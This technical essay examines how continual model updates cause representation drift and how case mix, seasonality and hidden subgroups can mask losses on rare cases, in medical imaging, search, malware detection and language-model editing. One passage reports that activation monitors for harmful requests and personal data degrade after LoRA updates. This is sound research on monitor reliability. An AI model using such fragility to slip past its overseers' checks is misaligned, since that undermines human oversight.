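Every layer after the first changed one faces two kinds of change at once. Let K stand for the inputs to a layer and W for its weights, so that its response is KW. If an update changes these to K′ and W′, the response changes by

K′W′ − KW = K(W′ − W) + (K′ − K)W′.

The term K(W′ − W) is the effect of the weight change on the old inputs, and (K′ − K)W′ is the effect of the input change under the new weights. Suppose a layer has one input, 2, and one weight, 3, and an update changes them to 2.5 and 4. The response rises by 4, from 6 to 10. Of this increase, 2 × 1 = 2 comes from the weight and 0.5 × 4 = 2 from the input.

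Freezing a layer removes only the weight term. If the hospital retrained the early layers of its model and froze the rest, the frozen layers' outputs would still change because their inputs would change. Wu makes the same point about AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts in language models. AlphaEdit restricts weight changes to those that preserve a layer's outputs for a set of old inputs, but continued training can change those inputs.

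The same split applies when the output head keeps training. If we ignore the biases, the margin changes by (a′ − a)·h + a′·e, where a′ is the new head's difference vector. The head can therefore cancel the harm from drift on rare cases if enough of them appear in its training data.

### How drift adds up over many updates

If update j moves a representation by v_j, the total drift after n updates is e = v₁ + … + v_n, and its squared length is

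‖e‖² = Σ‖v_j‖² + 2Σ_{i<j} v_i·v_j.

The products v_i·v_j measure how much the updates agree in direction. Suppose the hospital makes twelve monthly updates, and each moves a representation by one unit. The total drift is 12 units if they all point the same way, √12 (about 3.5) units if they are all at right angles to one another, and zero if each update reverses the one before. Si and Qin compared ways of protecting old tasks and found that the size and direction of each update depend partly on the training method.

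Changes in margin add up in the same way, except that only movement along a counts. A case with a margin of 0.5 that loses 0.05 at each monthly update reaches the boundary after ten updates, although each change is small. If the changes were the same size but random in sign, the typical total after ten updates would be about 0.16, and it would take about a hundred updates to reach 0.5.

Changes can accumulate both steadily and randomly in the same training run. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then continued training on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but internally they still represented a deleted rule in almost the same way as a permitted rule with the same meaning, and could use it as context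 for a correct prediction. This ability also declined, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

The time until the models stopped using the deleted rules was proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size, and the time until the representations degraded was proportional to 1/η². We would expect this if the early change came from consistent steps, which cover a distance of about ηt in t steps, and the later one from random steps, which cover about η√t. Halving the step size should therefore delay random drift more than a consistent push in the wrong direction, quadrupling the time for the first and only doubling it for the second. The optimiser affects these rates, and Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's cubic law, derived for plain gradient descent, implies an even stronger dependence on step size.

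A model pretrained on two languages and then trained on only one showed a similar gap between behaviour and representations. A deployed model might likewise start getting rare cases wrong while its representations still contain the information required to get them right.

### Three places to write an update

Wu compared how much drift different kinds of update cause and tested whether that drift predicts forgetting. The main experiment used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer language model with 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in a memory table. The model looks up rows of this table using the two- and three-token sequences (N-grams) in its input, and adds the result to the representation at the second layer.

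The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another: Northern Sami, Navajo, Armenian, Gulf Arabic, Albanian, Macedonian and Amharic. Each language was a separate task with 5,000 training examples. The output head stayed fixed throughout, so every change in the model's scores came from drift in the representation the head received.

Wu tried three ways of storing the updates. The N-gram method changed only the table rows that the current task's examples looked up. Shared LoRA kept training the same set of added matrices on every task. Merged LoRA trained a new set for each task and then merged it permanently into the main weights.

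After each task, Wu ran the same general maths and code problems through the model, along with 64 held-out examples from each task learned so far. Drift on the general problems is the change in their representations since the original model, and drift on a task's examples is the change since the model finished learning that task. Both are percentages of the representations' earlier size.

| After seven tasks | N-gram memory | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
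|---|---|---|---|
| Drift on general maths inputs | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Drift on general code inputs | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Average drift on learned tasks' inputs | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Average rise in loss on learned tasks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy over all seven tasks | 57% | 69% | 66% |
| Maths problems solved, of 128 (71 originally) | 68 | 94 | 32 |
| Code problems solved, of 64 (51 originally) | 55 | 55 | 52 |

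The N-gram method changed the representations of general inputs least, but it caused about as much forgetting of the learned tasks as shared LoRA did. Drift on general inputs was therefore a poor guide to forgetting. Drift on a learned task's own inputs was a much better guide, with a rank correlation of 0.85 with the rise in loss across 18 combinations of task and method. These combinations exclude the last task because no training followed it.

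A second experiment on Llama-3-8B gave a correlation of 0.71. That model has no built-in memory, so Wu added an empty table. Drift on general inputs averaged 6% with the table, 30% with merged LoRA and 51% with shared LoRA. Loss on learned tasks still rose by 0.69 with the table, compared with 0.46 for merged LoRA and 0.89 for shared LoRA. The merged version trained on more data than the other two, so this comparison is less controlled.

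The table protects general inputs better than learned tasks because general inputs look up fewer changed rows. An input that looks up none keeps exactly the same representation at every layer. General maths and code rarely use the rows that an inflection task rewrites, but the seven tasks share rows with one another, including those for the standard wording around each question. By the ninth layer, the N-gram method had changed the representations of learned tasks by 31% and those of general inputs by about 4%.

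The table also learned the hardest languages less well. Just after training on Northern Sami, the model got 13 of 64 test words right with the N-gram method and 31 or 32 with LoRA. For Navajo, it got 6 right with the N-gram method and 23 with LoRA. Accuracy on earlier tasks later fell by an average of 7.3 percentage points with the N-gram method, compared with 7.0 for merged LoRA and 11.7 for shared LoRA. The N-gram method's drop was small partly because the model had learned less and so had fewer correct answers to lose.

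General drift also changed differently over time under each method. With the N-gram method, drift on maths inputs reached 25% after the first task and then stayed between 21% and 26%. With shared LoRA it rose from 46% to 97%, and with merged LoRA it peaked at 76% before falling to 64%. The N-gram updates largely cancelled out, although they were not especially small. If the updates had been at right angles to one another, the square of the final drift would have equalled the sum of the squared individual updates. It was only 15% of that sum for the N-gram method, compared with about 40% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA.

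Drift also changed size as it passed through the network. On maths problems with the N-gram method, a 22% change in the input to the last layer's main processing block became a 75% change in its output, even though the block's weights stayed fixed. With shared LoRA, drift on maths fell from 139% at layer 36 to 100% at layer 48. Drift in a middle layer is therefore an unreliable measure of how much drift reaches the head.

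Large drift did not always make the model worse at maths. Merged LoRA moved the maths representations by 64% and the model solved 23 more maths problems than before, while shared LoRA moved them by 97% and the model solved 39 fewer. Much of the difference came from formatting. The number of answers that the scoring program could not read fell from 56 to 33 with merged LoRA and rose to 96 with shared LoRA.

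Wu also checked the margin of the first word or word fragment in each reference answer. On code, the original model ranked the correct one first in 60 cases, and it stayed first in all 60 under each of the three methods, despite drift of up to 39%. On maths there were only ten such cases. The correct one dropped from first place in four of them with the N-gram method, nine with shared LoRA and all ten with merged LoRA, even though merged LoRA solved the most problems. A maths solution can begin in many ways, so this drop need not mean a wrong answer.

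Wu concludes that a model that learns indefinitely should write new knowledge only to its memory table, because general drift stays limited there, and that better management of the table could reduce interference between tasks. Seven updates are weak evidence for a claim about indefinite learning. The main experiment used one task order and one random seed, and the 18 combinations behind the correlation are not independent because they share tasks and methods. Merged LoRA learned more and forgot less in these tests, which may matter more than low drift on general inputs to an operator worried mainly about rare cases learned after deployment.

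The correlation suggests that the hospital should measure drift on images of the rare disease, starting from a checkpoint that handled them well. Randomly chosen reference inputs would be mostly common cases and could miss drift on the rare disease.

### Indexes and classifiers fitted to old representations

Some systems store representations or pass them to separate components. For instance, a search service uses an encoder to turn each document into a vector, stores the vectors in an index, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's vector. If an update changes the encoder, the vectors of new queries may no longer match the stored ones.

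A search can return the wrong document after an encoder update even when the new encoder is just as good as the old one. Suppose the index stores document A as (1, 0) and document B as (0, 1), and the encoder maps a query about A to (1, 0). An update then rotates the encoder's outputs by 90 degrees anticlockwise, but the index keeps the old document vectors. The same query now becomes (0, 1) and retrieves B. If the service also re-encoded the documents, all the distances would stay the same and the query would still retrieve A.

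An index may contain billions of vectors, so re-encoding everything takes a lot of compute. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) instead trains a small function to translate new queries into the old space, using a sample of items encoded by both models. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) estimates how far queries have moved and subtracts the difference. Because the old queries are unavailable, it estimates their drift from current ones, and it would miscorrect a rare kind of query that moved differently. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that when a system moves completely to a new model, reusing the old index only postpones the re-encoding.

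Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations have the same problem. Developers use them for tasks such as flagging harmful requests or personal data. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such classifiers on two language models and tested them unchanged on updated versions of the models. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of tests after LoRA training, compared with 1% to 3% when the update only stored the weights or activations at lower precision. Classifiers for personal data were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of all their tests, and those for refusals were the least fragile, at 8%.

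The new activations usually still contained the information. Retraining the classifiers on them recovered most of the lost performance. In separate tests, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, and this repaired all 111 classifiers that needed it.

Other results are more mixed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on base models can carry over to models derived from them. The margin identity allows classifiers either to carry over or to fail, because a rotation harms a linear classifier only if it moves cases along the direction the classifier uses. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a fixed classifier's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a language model trained on coding tasks, while the score of a classifier refitted at each checkpoint fell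 to 0.792. Refitting avoided about half of the loss, and the rest may reflect information that had become harder to extract or had disappeared.

A model's own output head can stop matching its representations in the same way. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) calls a loss of accuracy shallow forgetting if a new linear classifier trained on the same representations could recover it, and deep forgetting if the representations themselves no longer separate the classes as well. In the image networks it tested, replaying a small number of old examples prevented most deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting persisted until the networks replayed far more. Networks pretrained on other data showed almost no deep forgetting. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) examined finer details within the representations and found that much of the old information remained recoverable,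 although some became harder to read.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of stored examples. Many different boundaries can classify a handful of old images correctly, and most will misclassify other images of the same class. If the hospital keeps only ten images of the rare disease, its model could classify all ten correctly after every update and still miss many new patients. Refitting the head might recover those cases, but that would require more labelled examples of the disease than the hospital has stored.

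## How case mix and season hide losses on rare cases

A model's overall error rate is an average over different kinds of case, weighted by how many of each kind arrive. Rare cases carry little weight, so a model can get much worse at them while the average barely changes. The weights also change with the case mix, so the average can rise or fall even when the model stays the same.

### Splitting a change in overall error

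Suppose an operator divides the cases into slices that do not overlap and together cover every case. If slice s has a share q_s of the cases and an error rate e_s, the overall error is

E = Σ_s q_s e_s.

Between an earlier period and a later one, marked with primes, it changes by

E′ − E = Σ_s (q′_s − q_s) ē_s + Σ_s q̄_s (e′_s − e_s),

where a bar means the average of the earlier and later values. The first sum is the mix term, the part of the change that comes from receiving different cases. The second is the within-slice term, the part that comes from doing better or worse on the same kinds of case.

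Suppose an update lowers the hospital model's error on the 9,900 common cases from 5% to 4.5% and raises its error on the 100 rare ones from 20% to 50%. The shares stay the same, so the mix term is zero. Common cases contribute 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.495 percentage points to the within-slice term, and rare cases contribute 0.01 × 30 = +0.3. Overall error falls from 5.15% to 4.96%. The new checkpoint makes about 50 fewer errors on common cases and 30 more on rare ones, so it would pass a release rule based on overall error.

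The loss would be hard to see even without the improvement on common cases. If common-case error had stayed at 5%, overall error would have risen by 0.3 points, to 5.45%. With 10,000 cases a month, the difference between two months' error rates has a standard deviation of about 0.31 points from chance alone, so an operator could easily mistake the rise for noise.

The case mix also determines which of the two checkpoints has the lower overall error. The new checkpoint's error is lower as long as the disease affects less than about 1.64% of patients. If an outbreak doubled the disease's share to 2% this month, the old checkpoint's error would be 5.30% and the new one's 5.41%, so the new checkpoint would do worse even though it had the lower error on last month's cases.

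### Easier and harder seasons

Now suppose the model gets 2% of easy images and 10% of hard ones wrong, and that hard images make up 40% of cases in winter and 20% in summer. Overall error falls from 5.2% in winter to 3.6% in summer although the model has not changed, so the mix term accounts for the whole 1.6-point fall.

An easier season can even hide a loss on every slice. If a spring update raises error to 2.5% on easy images and 15% on hard ones, overall error in summer is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.0%, still below the winter figure. The mix term is −2.05 points and the within-slice term is +1.85. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. When the share of hard images returns to 40% the next winter, overall error will rise to 7.5%, months after the update that caused the increase.

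The size of each term depends partly on convention. The within-slice term would be 2.3 points with winter's shares and 1.4 with summer's, and the formula above averages the two. All three versions show a loss here, but when some slices improve and others get worse, the choice of shares can change the term's sign.

An operator who keeps old checkpoints can remove the effect of the mix, without knowing the slices, by running the old and new models on the same cases. On the summer cases, the winter checkpoint would have an error of 3.6%, against 5.0% for the updated model, which reveals the loss. But this comparison still averages over slices. In the rare-disease example, the old checkpoint would have an error of 5.15% and the new one 4.96%, so the update would look like an improvement. A fixed test set, like the one in Afdideh and colleagues' sepsis system, has the same limitation. It keeps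 the mix constant between rounds, but a rare slice still has little weight in the average.

### Case-mix effects in medical records

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, analysed 2.57 million medical incidents that the emergency services of Spain's Valencian region recorded between 2014 and 2025. They trained classifiers to predict from the dispatcher's free-text notes whether an incident posed an immediate threat to life. They trained each classifier on all the data up to a given year and tested it on every year.

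Every classifier's AUROC peaked on the 2020 calls, regardless of which years it had trained on, so the calls themselves had probably changed. The researchers attribute the peak to the COVID-19 lockdown, which sharply reduced the variety of injuries and routine emergencies and left more uniform incidents that were easier to classify. If the service had updated a model every year, its staff might have credited the 2020 improvement to the latest update and blamed the next one when performance fell back.

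The explanation is plausible, but it was inferred after the events. Fernández-Narro and colleagues do not report error rates by type of incident, so the size of the mix term is unknown. They also found a change in the text of the notes in March 2020 but had not identified its source.

The notes also varied strongly with the season. When the researchers compared the distribution of the text month by month, warm and cold months separated along one direction. The comparison used only the wording of the notes, and the performance tests were yearly, so this is evidence that the inputs changed with the season, but not that accuracy did. The researchers recommend evaluating each season separately when a model receives seasonal data.

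Changes in case mix can also mislead people who track patient outcomes. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites work by Cheng and colleagues on how the age distribution of COVID-19 cases in the United States kept shifting during the pandemic, which confounded estimates of how much mortality had improved. If the average patient becomes younger, overall mortality falls even when the risk at each age stays the same.

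A sudden change in an aggregate metric can also come from the record system rather than the patients. Zhou and colleagues cite a study of intensive-care records in which AUROC for predicting deaths dropped when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. Case mix is therefore only one possible explanation, and an operator needs figures for each slice to test it.

Researchers commonly pool several years of records and choose test patients at random, which often discards the information needed to detect these effects. The result is one figure for an average mix of cases that may not match any actual month. Zhou and colleagues reported that none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning for health accounted for time in their evaluations. They also tested models on six medical data sources and found that, for several datasets, random splits overestimated how well the models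 would perform after deployment.

Even Zhou and colleagues' tests of chest X-ray models over time give rare findings little weight. They averaged the AUROCs for 14 labels, weighting each by how common the label was. If a label made up 1% of all positive labels, a drop of 0.30 in its AUROC would lower the average by only 0.003.

### Hidden subgroups within a diagnosis

The hospital could catch the loss in the first example by tracking sensitivity, which falls from 80% to 50%. But sensitivity is an average over everyone with the disease, so it can hide a loss on forms that are rarer or harder to see. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a single label covers several distinct subgroups and nobody has recorded which case belongs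 to which.

Their first example was a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994. A radiologist labeled the test images in more detail, including each fracture's location and visibility. Sensitivity was 98.1% for all 643 fractures, but 91.1% for the 81 cervical fractures (those across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% for the 38 subtle ones.

The subtle fractures make up about 6% of the total, so the model could get much worse at detecting them without attracting attention. If an update cut sensitivity on them from 90% to 50%, the model would miss about 15 more fractures, but overall sensitivity would fall only to about 95.7%.

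The second example, pneumothorax, was more serious. It is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can be fatal if untreated and is usually treated by inserting a drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested an existing model on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When the radiologist reviewed the model's errors, many of the missed cases had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains and compared the cases with and without them.

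The model's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a chest drain and 0.77 without one. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital using such a model to decide whom to see first would need it to work on untreated patients, for whom it performed worst.

How well a model does on a group depends on more than how rare the group is. On a third dataset, of bones and joints, the model separated normal from abnormal images with an AUROC of 0.91. Images with metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal ones, but the model scored 0.98 on them because hardware is easy to see. Degenerative joint disease made up 43%, and the model scored 0.76 on it. The signs of the disease are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60% of these images as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues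 thought this weakness was unlikely to matter clinically, since degenerative disease is seldom urgent or unexpected.

These experiments examined fixed models at a single point in time, so they show how an average can hide a weak subgroup but not how updates affect one. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) comes closer, testing what happens when developers add training data to intensive care models. It reports that in every case at one test hospital, AUROC rose overall but fell significantly for Black patients. It also found no significant relationship between the change in a subgroup's AUROC and the number of its patients added to the training data.

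*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each subgroup with all the remaining cases instead of with the overall figure, which includes the subgroup itself and so makes the gap look smaller. For a subgroup with 40% of the cases, the gap in accuracy to the overall figure is only 60% of the gap to the remaining cases. The paper also corrects for the number of subgroups tested, because a search through many of them will find some large differences by chance.

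According to *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, much of the guidance on evaluating models concerns comparing two models on the same test set. Both models are tested on the same cases, so the differences between cases largely cancel out. Two subgroups contain different patients, so comparing them needs different statistics. Operators of continually learning models therefore have reason to run the old and new checkpoints on the same rare cases rather than compare one month's rare cases with the next month's. Finding unlabelled subgroups is harder and needs its own methods.

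### Why slice AUROCs do not add up

Overall accuracy is the average of the slices' accuracies, weighted by each slice's share of the cases. Statisticians call such a metric collapsible. AUROC is not collapsible, because it also depends on how the model ranks cases from different slices against each other.

The theorem in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the extra terms explicit:

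AUROC = Σ_i Σ_j p_i n_j A_ij.

Here p_i is the share of all diseased cases that are in slice i, n_j is the share of all healthy cases that are in slice j, and A_ij is the probability that a diseased case from slice i scores higher than a healthy case from slice j. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) also sets out the four terms for two slices. A₁₁ and A₂₂ are the AUROCs within each slice, and A₁₂ and A₂₁ can vary widely without changing them.

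Suppose the hospital has two scanners, A and B, with the same disease rate among their patients. On scanner A, healthy patients score 0.1 and diseased patients 0.3. On scanner B, healthy patients score 0.6 and diseased patients 0.8. The ranking is perfect on each scanner, so both have an AUROC of 1. But every diseased patient from A scores below every healthy patient from B, so if each scanner handles half the patients, the overall AUROC is 0.75.

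If scanner B's share then falls to 10%, the overall AUROC rises to 0.91, although neither the model nor its performance on either scanner has changed. The perfect values for each scanner are also misleading, because all patients enter the same queue and a threshold of 0.5 would flag everyone from B and nobody from A. Wang, Hong and colleagues, in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, make a similar criticism of fairness metrics that ignore comparisons between groups.

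*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) compares the AUROC over all cases with an average of the AUROCs within clusters. A large gap between the two indicates that much of the overall result depends on comparisons between cases in different clusters.

The cross-slice terms can also change which of two models looks better. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) prove in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that one score can have a higher AUROC than another in every slice and every mixture of two slices, but a lower one in a mixture of three. In their example, the first score ranks cases perfectly within each slice, but ranks cases from different slices almost entirely by which slice they come from. Its AUROC is 1 in a single slice, 0.75 in an equal mixture of two and 0.667 in an equal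 mixture of three. The second score has an AUROC of 0.708 whatever the mixture, so it does better only when all three slices are present. An operator who checked only single slices and pairs of slices would choose the first score.

Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether such reversals occur in practice by reanalysing 11,019 answers from a language model to questions from four datasets. They compared 35 methods for estimating which answers were wrong. Using half of the answers, they found 239 pairs of methods in which one beat the other on each of the four datasets. In 66 of those pairs, some mixture of the datasets reversed the result. Mixing two datasets was enough to produce every reversal, so the three-group problem remains theoretical for now.

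The reversals depended on how the researchers marked the answers. They found 62 reversals in the other half of the data, but only 13 held up on new answers under all three definitions of a correct answer. In a separate test on distorted photographs, they grouped the distortions into four families. Fifteen comparisons had the same winner in every family, and none of them reversed under any mixture. When the researchers used 15 narrower groups, 14 comparisons had the same winner in every group. One of these reversed, by at least 0.05, and three cases remained undecided.

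Putting each method's scores on a common scale across the datasets removed all 66 reversals. The hospital could do something similar by replacing each score with its rank among scores from the same scanner. But this would discard real differences in risk between the scanners' patients. If scanner B served the emergency department, its patients might deserve higher scores on average.

### Eleven months of new malware

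A malware detector's decline over time illustrates both problems, a change in case mix and an AUROC that hardly moves. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained a set of decision trees on three months of malicious and harmless programs from the public BODMAS dataset. Canale set the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate on the training data, then tested the detector on each of the next eleven months. Canale also retrained a second version every month.

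The fixed detector's AUROC never fell below 0.9986. Over the same period, malware from families (groups of related programs) absent from its training data rose from 1.3% of a month's malware to a peak of 18.1%. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this new malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. Its false-positive rate was also far above the intended 0.1% in two of the months.

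| Month | Malware from new families | New families caught | All malware caught | False-positive rate | All malware caught, retrained monthly | False-positive rate, retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 1.3% | 70% | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| January 2020 | 1.8% | 78% | 98.5% | 0.35% | 99.1% | 0.34% |
| February 2020 | 2.3% | 75% | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
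| May 2020 | 11.9% | 96% | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| July 2020 | 18.1% | 94% | 96.2% | 0.06% | 99.5% | 0.19% |
| September 2020 | 11.7% | 89% | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

AUROC was a poor guide here because it covers every threshold, while the detector operates at one extreme. False-positive rates up to 0.1% account for only a thousandth of the area that AUROC measures. A detector that caught nothing at those rates and everything at higher ones would still have an AUROC of 0.999, which is higher than this detector's AUROC in its worst month.

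The decomposition also helps explain the 1.6-point fall in overall detection between November and July. Detection of known families, calculated from the published figures, fell from about 98.2% in November to 96.7% in July. With the change split as before, the larger share of new families lowered overall detection by 2.6 points, and poorer detection of known families lowered it by another 1.3. Better detection of new families raised it by 2.3 points. This 2.3-point estimate is uncertain because new families were such a small part of November's malware that the 70% figure may be based on few programs.

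Monthly retraining helped in most of the months shown, but not consistently. In July and September, the retrained detector caught 99.5% of all malware, against 96.2% for the fixed one. In July, the retrained detector may have caught more partly because it had a lower effective threshold for flagging malware, since its false-positive rate was also three times the fixed detector's. In February, retraining cut false positives from 0.62% to 0.03% but also lowered detection by 2.7 percentage points. In January, it barely changed the excess of false positives.

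Canale concludes that drift appears in calibration and in the detection rate for new families long before it appears in AUROC, and recommends monitoring how often scores cross the alert threshold. The evidence for that order comes from one dataset. A neural network that Canale tested on a different malware collection kept its detection rate above 99.8% for four months. Canale reports the detection rate for new families only for the fixed detector, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from retraining came from new families and how much from familiar ones.

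## How learning from recent data erodes rare and out-of-season cases

A case influences a weight update only through its own gradient. When an operator trains a model on the latest month's data, rare cases supply few gradients and out-of-season cases supply none, but training on the other cases keeps changing the weights that both depend on.

### How much of an update comes from rare cases

Let g_r be the average gradient of the loss over rare cases, g_c the average over common cases, and q the rare cases' share of the training data. One training step of size η changes the average loss on rare cases by approximately

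ΔL_r ≈ −η[q‖g_r‖² + (1 − q) g_r·g_c].

The term q‖g_r‖² comes from the rare cases themselves. It always lowers their loss, but it shrinks as q does. The other term comes from learning on common cases, and it can lower or raise the loss on rare ones. If q is 1% and the two gradients are equally long, the step makes the model worse on rare cases once the angle between the gradients exceeds about 90.6 degrees, which is only a slight conflict. When a disease is out of season, q is zero, so only the second term remains.

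Training in small batches also makes the training signal from rare diseases irregular. If a disease appears in 1% of images, about 53% of random 64-image batches contain no case of it. If it appears in 0.1% of images, about 94% of batches contain none.

Rarity alone does not stop a disease from influencing training, because the model's mistakes on it produce large gradients. With the usual log loss, each image pushes its score up or down in proportion to the gap between the correct answer (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. Suppose the hospital's model gives its 100 diseased patients an average probability of 50.5% and its 9,900 healthy patients an average of 0.5%. The diseased patients push scores up by a total of 100 × 0.495 = 49.5, and the healthy patients push them down by 9,900 × 0.005 = 49.5. These pushes cancel, so the head's bias b, which all scores share, does not change.

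Now suppose the disease disappears for the summer. In the first month, 10,000 healthy patients push b down by 50, and there are no diseased patients to push it back up. As the probabilities shrink, b falls more slowly, but it keeps falling until the disease returns. By then, many diseased patients may score below the threshold.

A fall in b alone is easy to repair because it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking intact. Changes to the shared representation are harder to repair. Over the summer, a feature that once separated the disease from old scarring might come to separate two common conditions instead, and the new data would include no patients with the disease to counteract the change.

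### How quickly old examples lose influence

Some operators deliberately give recent examples more weight. A common scheme sets the weight of an example that is a months old at

2^(−a/H),

where H is the half-life. With a half-life of one month, a nine-month-old example has 1/512, or about 0.2%, of the weight of a new one. Suppose that a winter infection brings the hospital 100 cases in each of December, January and February and none in other months. At the end of November, last winter's 300 cases together weigh about a third as much as one new case.

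A longer half-life protects the winter cases but makes the model slower to adapt. If specialists changed their diagnostic criteria three months ago, examples labelled under the old criteria still carry part of the total weight. The table assumes a long history with the same number of cases every month.

| Half-life | Weight of a nine-month-old example | Share of total weight on examples from before the change |
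|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 3 months | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 months | 59% | 84% |

No single half-life suits both problems, because the infection looks the same every winter and its old examples remain valid, while the old criteria are now wrong.

Continuing training from the last checkpoint favours recent data even if the operator never sets a half-life. If a single weight w tracks a target y through the update w ← (1 − α)w + αy, every later step multiplies an example's influence by 1 − α, so with α = 0.001 the influence halves about every 693 steps. In a network, influence fades at different rates along different directions in weight space. New examples overwrite earlier learning only along the directions of their gradients, so what the model learned about a winter disease could last through the summer almost unchanged if it relies on features no other case uses.

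### What a replay store holds of a rare condition

Replay restores some of the missing gradients if the store contains the cases that produce them. Suppose the hospital stores 2,000 examples drawn uniformly from everything it has seen, and another disease affects 0.1% of patients. The store then holds two cases of that disease on average. The chance that it holds none is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%, and the chance of at most one is about 41%. A uniform store would need about 300,000 examples to match the 300 images per class that Si and Qin replayed.

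The few stored cases also change over time, because reservoir sampling, a standard way to keep a uniform sample of a long stream, replaces stored examples at random as new ones arrive. If cases arrive at a steady rate, an example in the store at the end of the first year has a 50% chance of still being there at the end of the second. A store of the latest 2,000 examples would be worse for seasonal diseases, because at 10,000 cases a month it would cover only about the last six days.

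The hospital could instead reserve 100 of the 2,000 places for the 0.1% disease. At ten cases a month, filling them would take ten months. The disease would then make up 5% of the store, and a model trained on the store alone would learn odds of disease about 53 times too high. The hospital would have to weight the examples or correct the probabilities afterwards. It would also have to know that a group exists before it could reserve places for it. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, patients with a collapsed lung and no drain had the same label as treated patients, so a store organised by label could fill up with the treated ones.

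Firms that cannot keep old examples can try to rebuild them from the model. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2024) does this with a method called ReCL. It relies on a theoretical result that training pushes certain networks without bias terms towards weights that are approximately a weighted sum of the network's gradients on individual training examples. ReCL starts from random noise and adjusts it until the gradients on the made-up examples add up to the network's weights in this way, then mixes the rebuilt examples with the new data. It assigns the rebuilt examples evenly to the classes, so a rare class gets as many as a common one, but it cannot restore variety that the rare class's original examples never had. The procedure also adapts an attack for extracting private training data, which would concern a hospital.

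The first tests used public image collections. In 2026, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues added data from precision machining at Bosch, including streaming machine data, and found large gains there as well. Feuerriegel's study of 25 Bosch product configurations over five years found that continual-learning methods cut cost indicators by more than 40%. This is good evidence that continual learning can save a factory money, but weaker evidence about rare configurations, because overall costs could fall even if predictions got worse for a machine that the factory seldom runs.

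### Training data that arrive in cycles

Seasonal conditions recur, and an operator can exploit this. In *Semi-Cyclic Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Eichner, Koren and colleagues (2019) analysed this recurring pattern in federated learning, in which phones train a shared model without sending their raw data to a server. In each round, the server picks a few hundred phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Their owners are mostly asleep, so the phones of English speakers in India and in America tend to train the model at different hours.

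Eichner and colleagues model training as K cycles, such as days. Each cycle has m blocks, such as "day" and "night", and each block supplies n examples from its own fixed distribution. The goal is one set of weights that does well on average over all blocks. If the examples arrived in random order, the excess error (the loss above that of the best possible weights) would shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T = Kmn is the total number of examples. They prove that when examples arrive in blocks, the excess error in the worst case shrinks only in proportion to 1/K, however many examples each block contains.

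The proof uses a problem in which training can find a good compromise between two blocks only by alternating between them. Each visit to a block brings training one stage closer to the compromise, however long the visit lasts. Ignoring constants, the guarantee is worse than for random order by a factor of √(mn/K), where K is the number of cycles through the blocks and mn is the number of steps per cycle. Eichner and colleagues give the example of a keyboard model that trained for 1.2 million steps over four or five days. With daily cycles of 300,000 steps, the factor is roughly 250.

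The hospital's cycle is a year, so five years of data give K = 5. In the worst case, beyond some number of patients per winter, only more winters of data would help. The bound is for the hardest convex problems (convex means the loss has a single valley), so it may not describe typical ones.

One remedy is to keep a separate model for each block. Training still runs as a single chain through all the blocks, but the operator builds each block's model by averaging only the weights that training passed through during that block. Averaged over blocks, these models have the same guarantee as training in random order, and the guarantee does not weaken as the number of blocks grows. Training an independent model for each block also works, but for m blocks it needs about m times as much data because the models share nothing. When the operator doesn't know how similar the blocks are, a third method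 runs both the shared chain and the independent ones and learns how much to rely on each.

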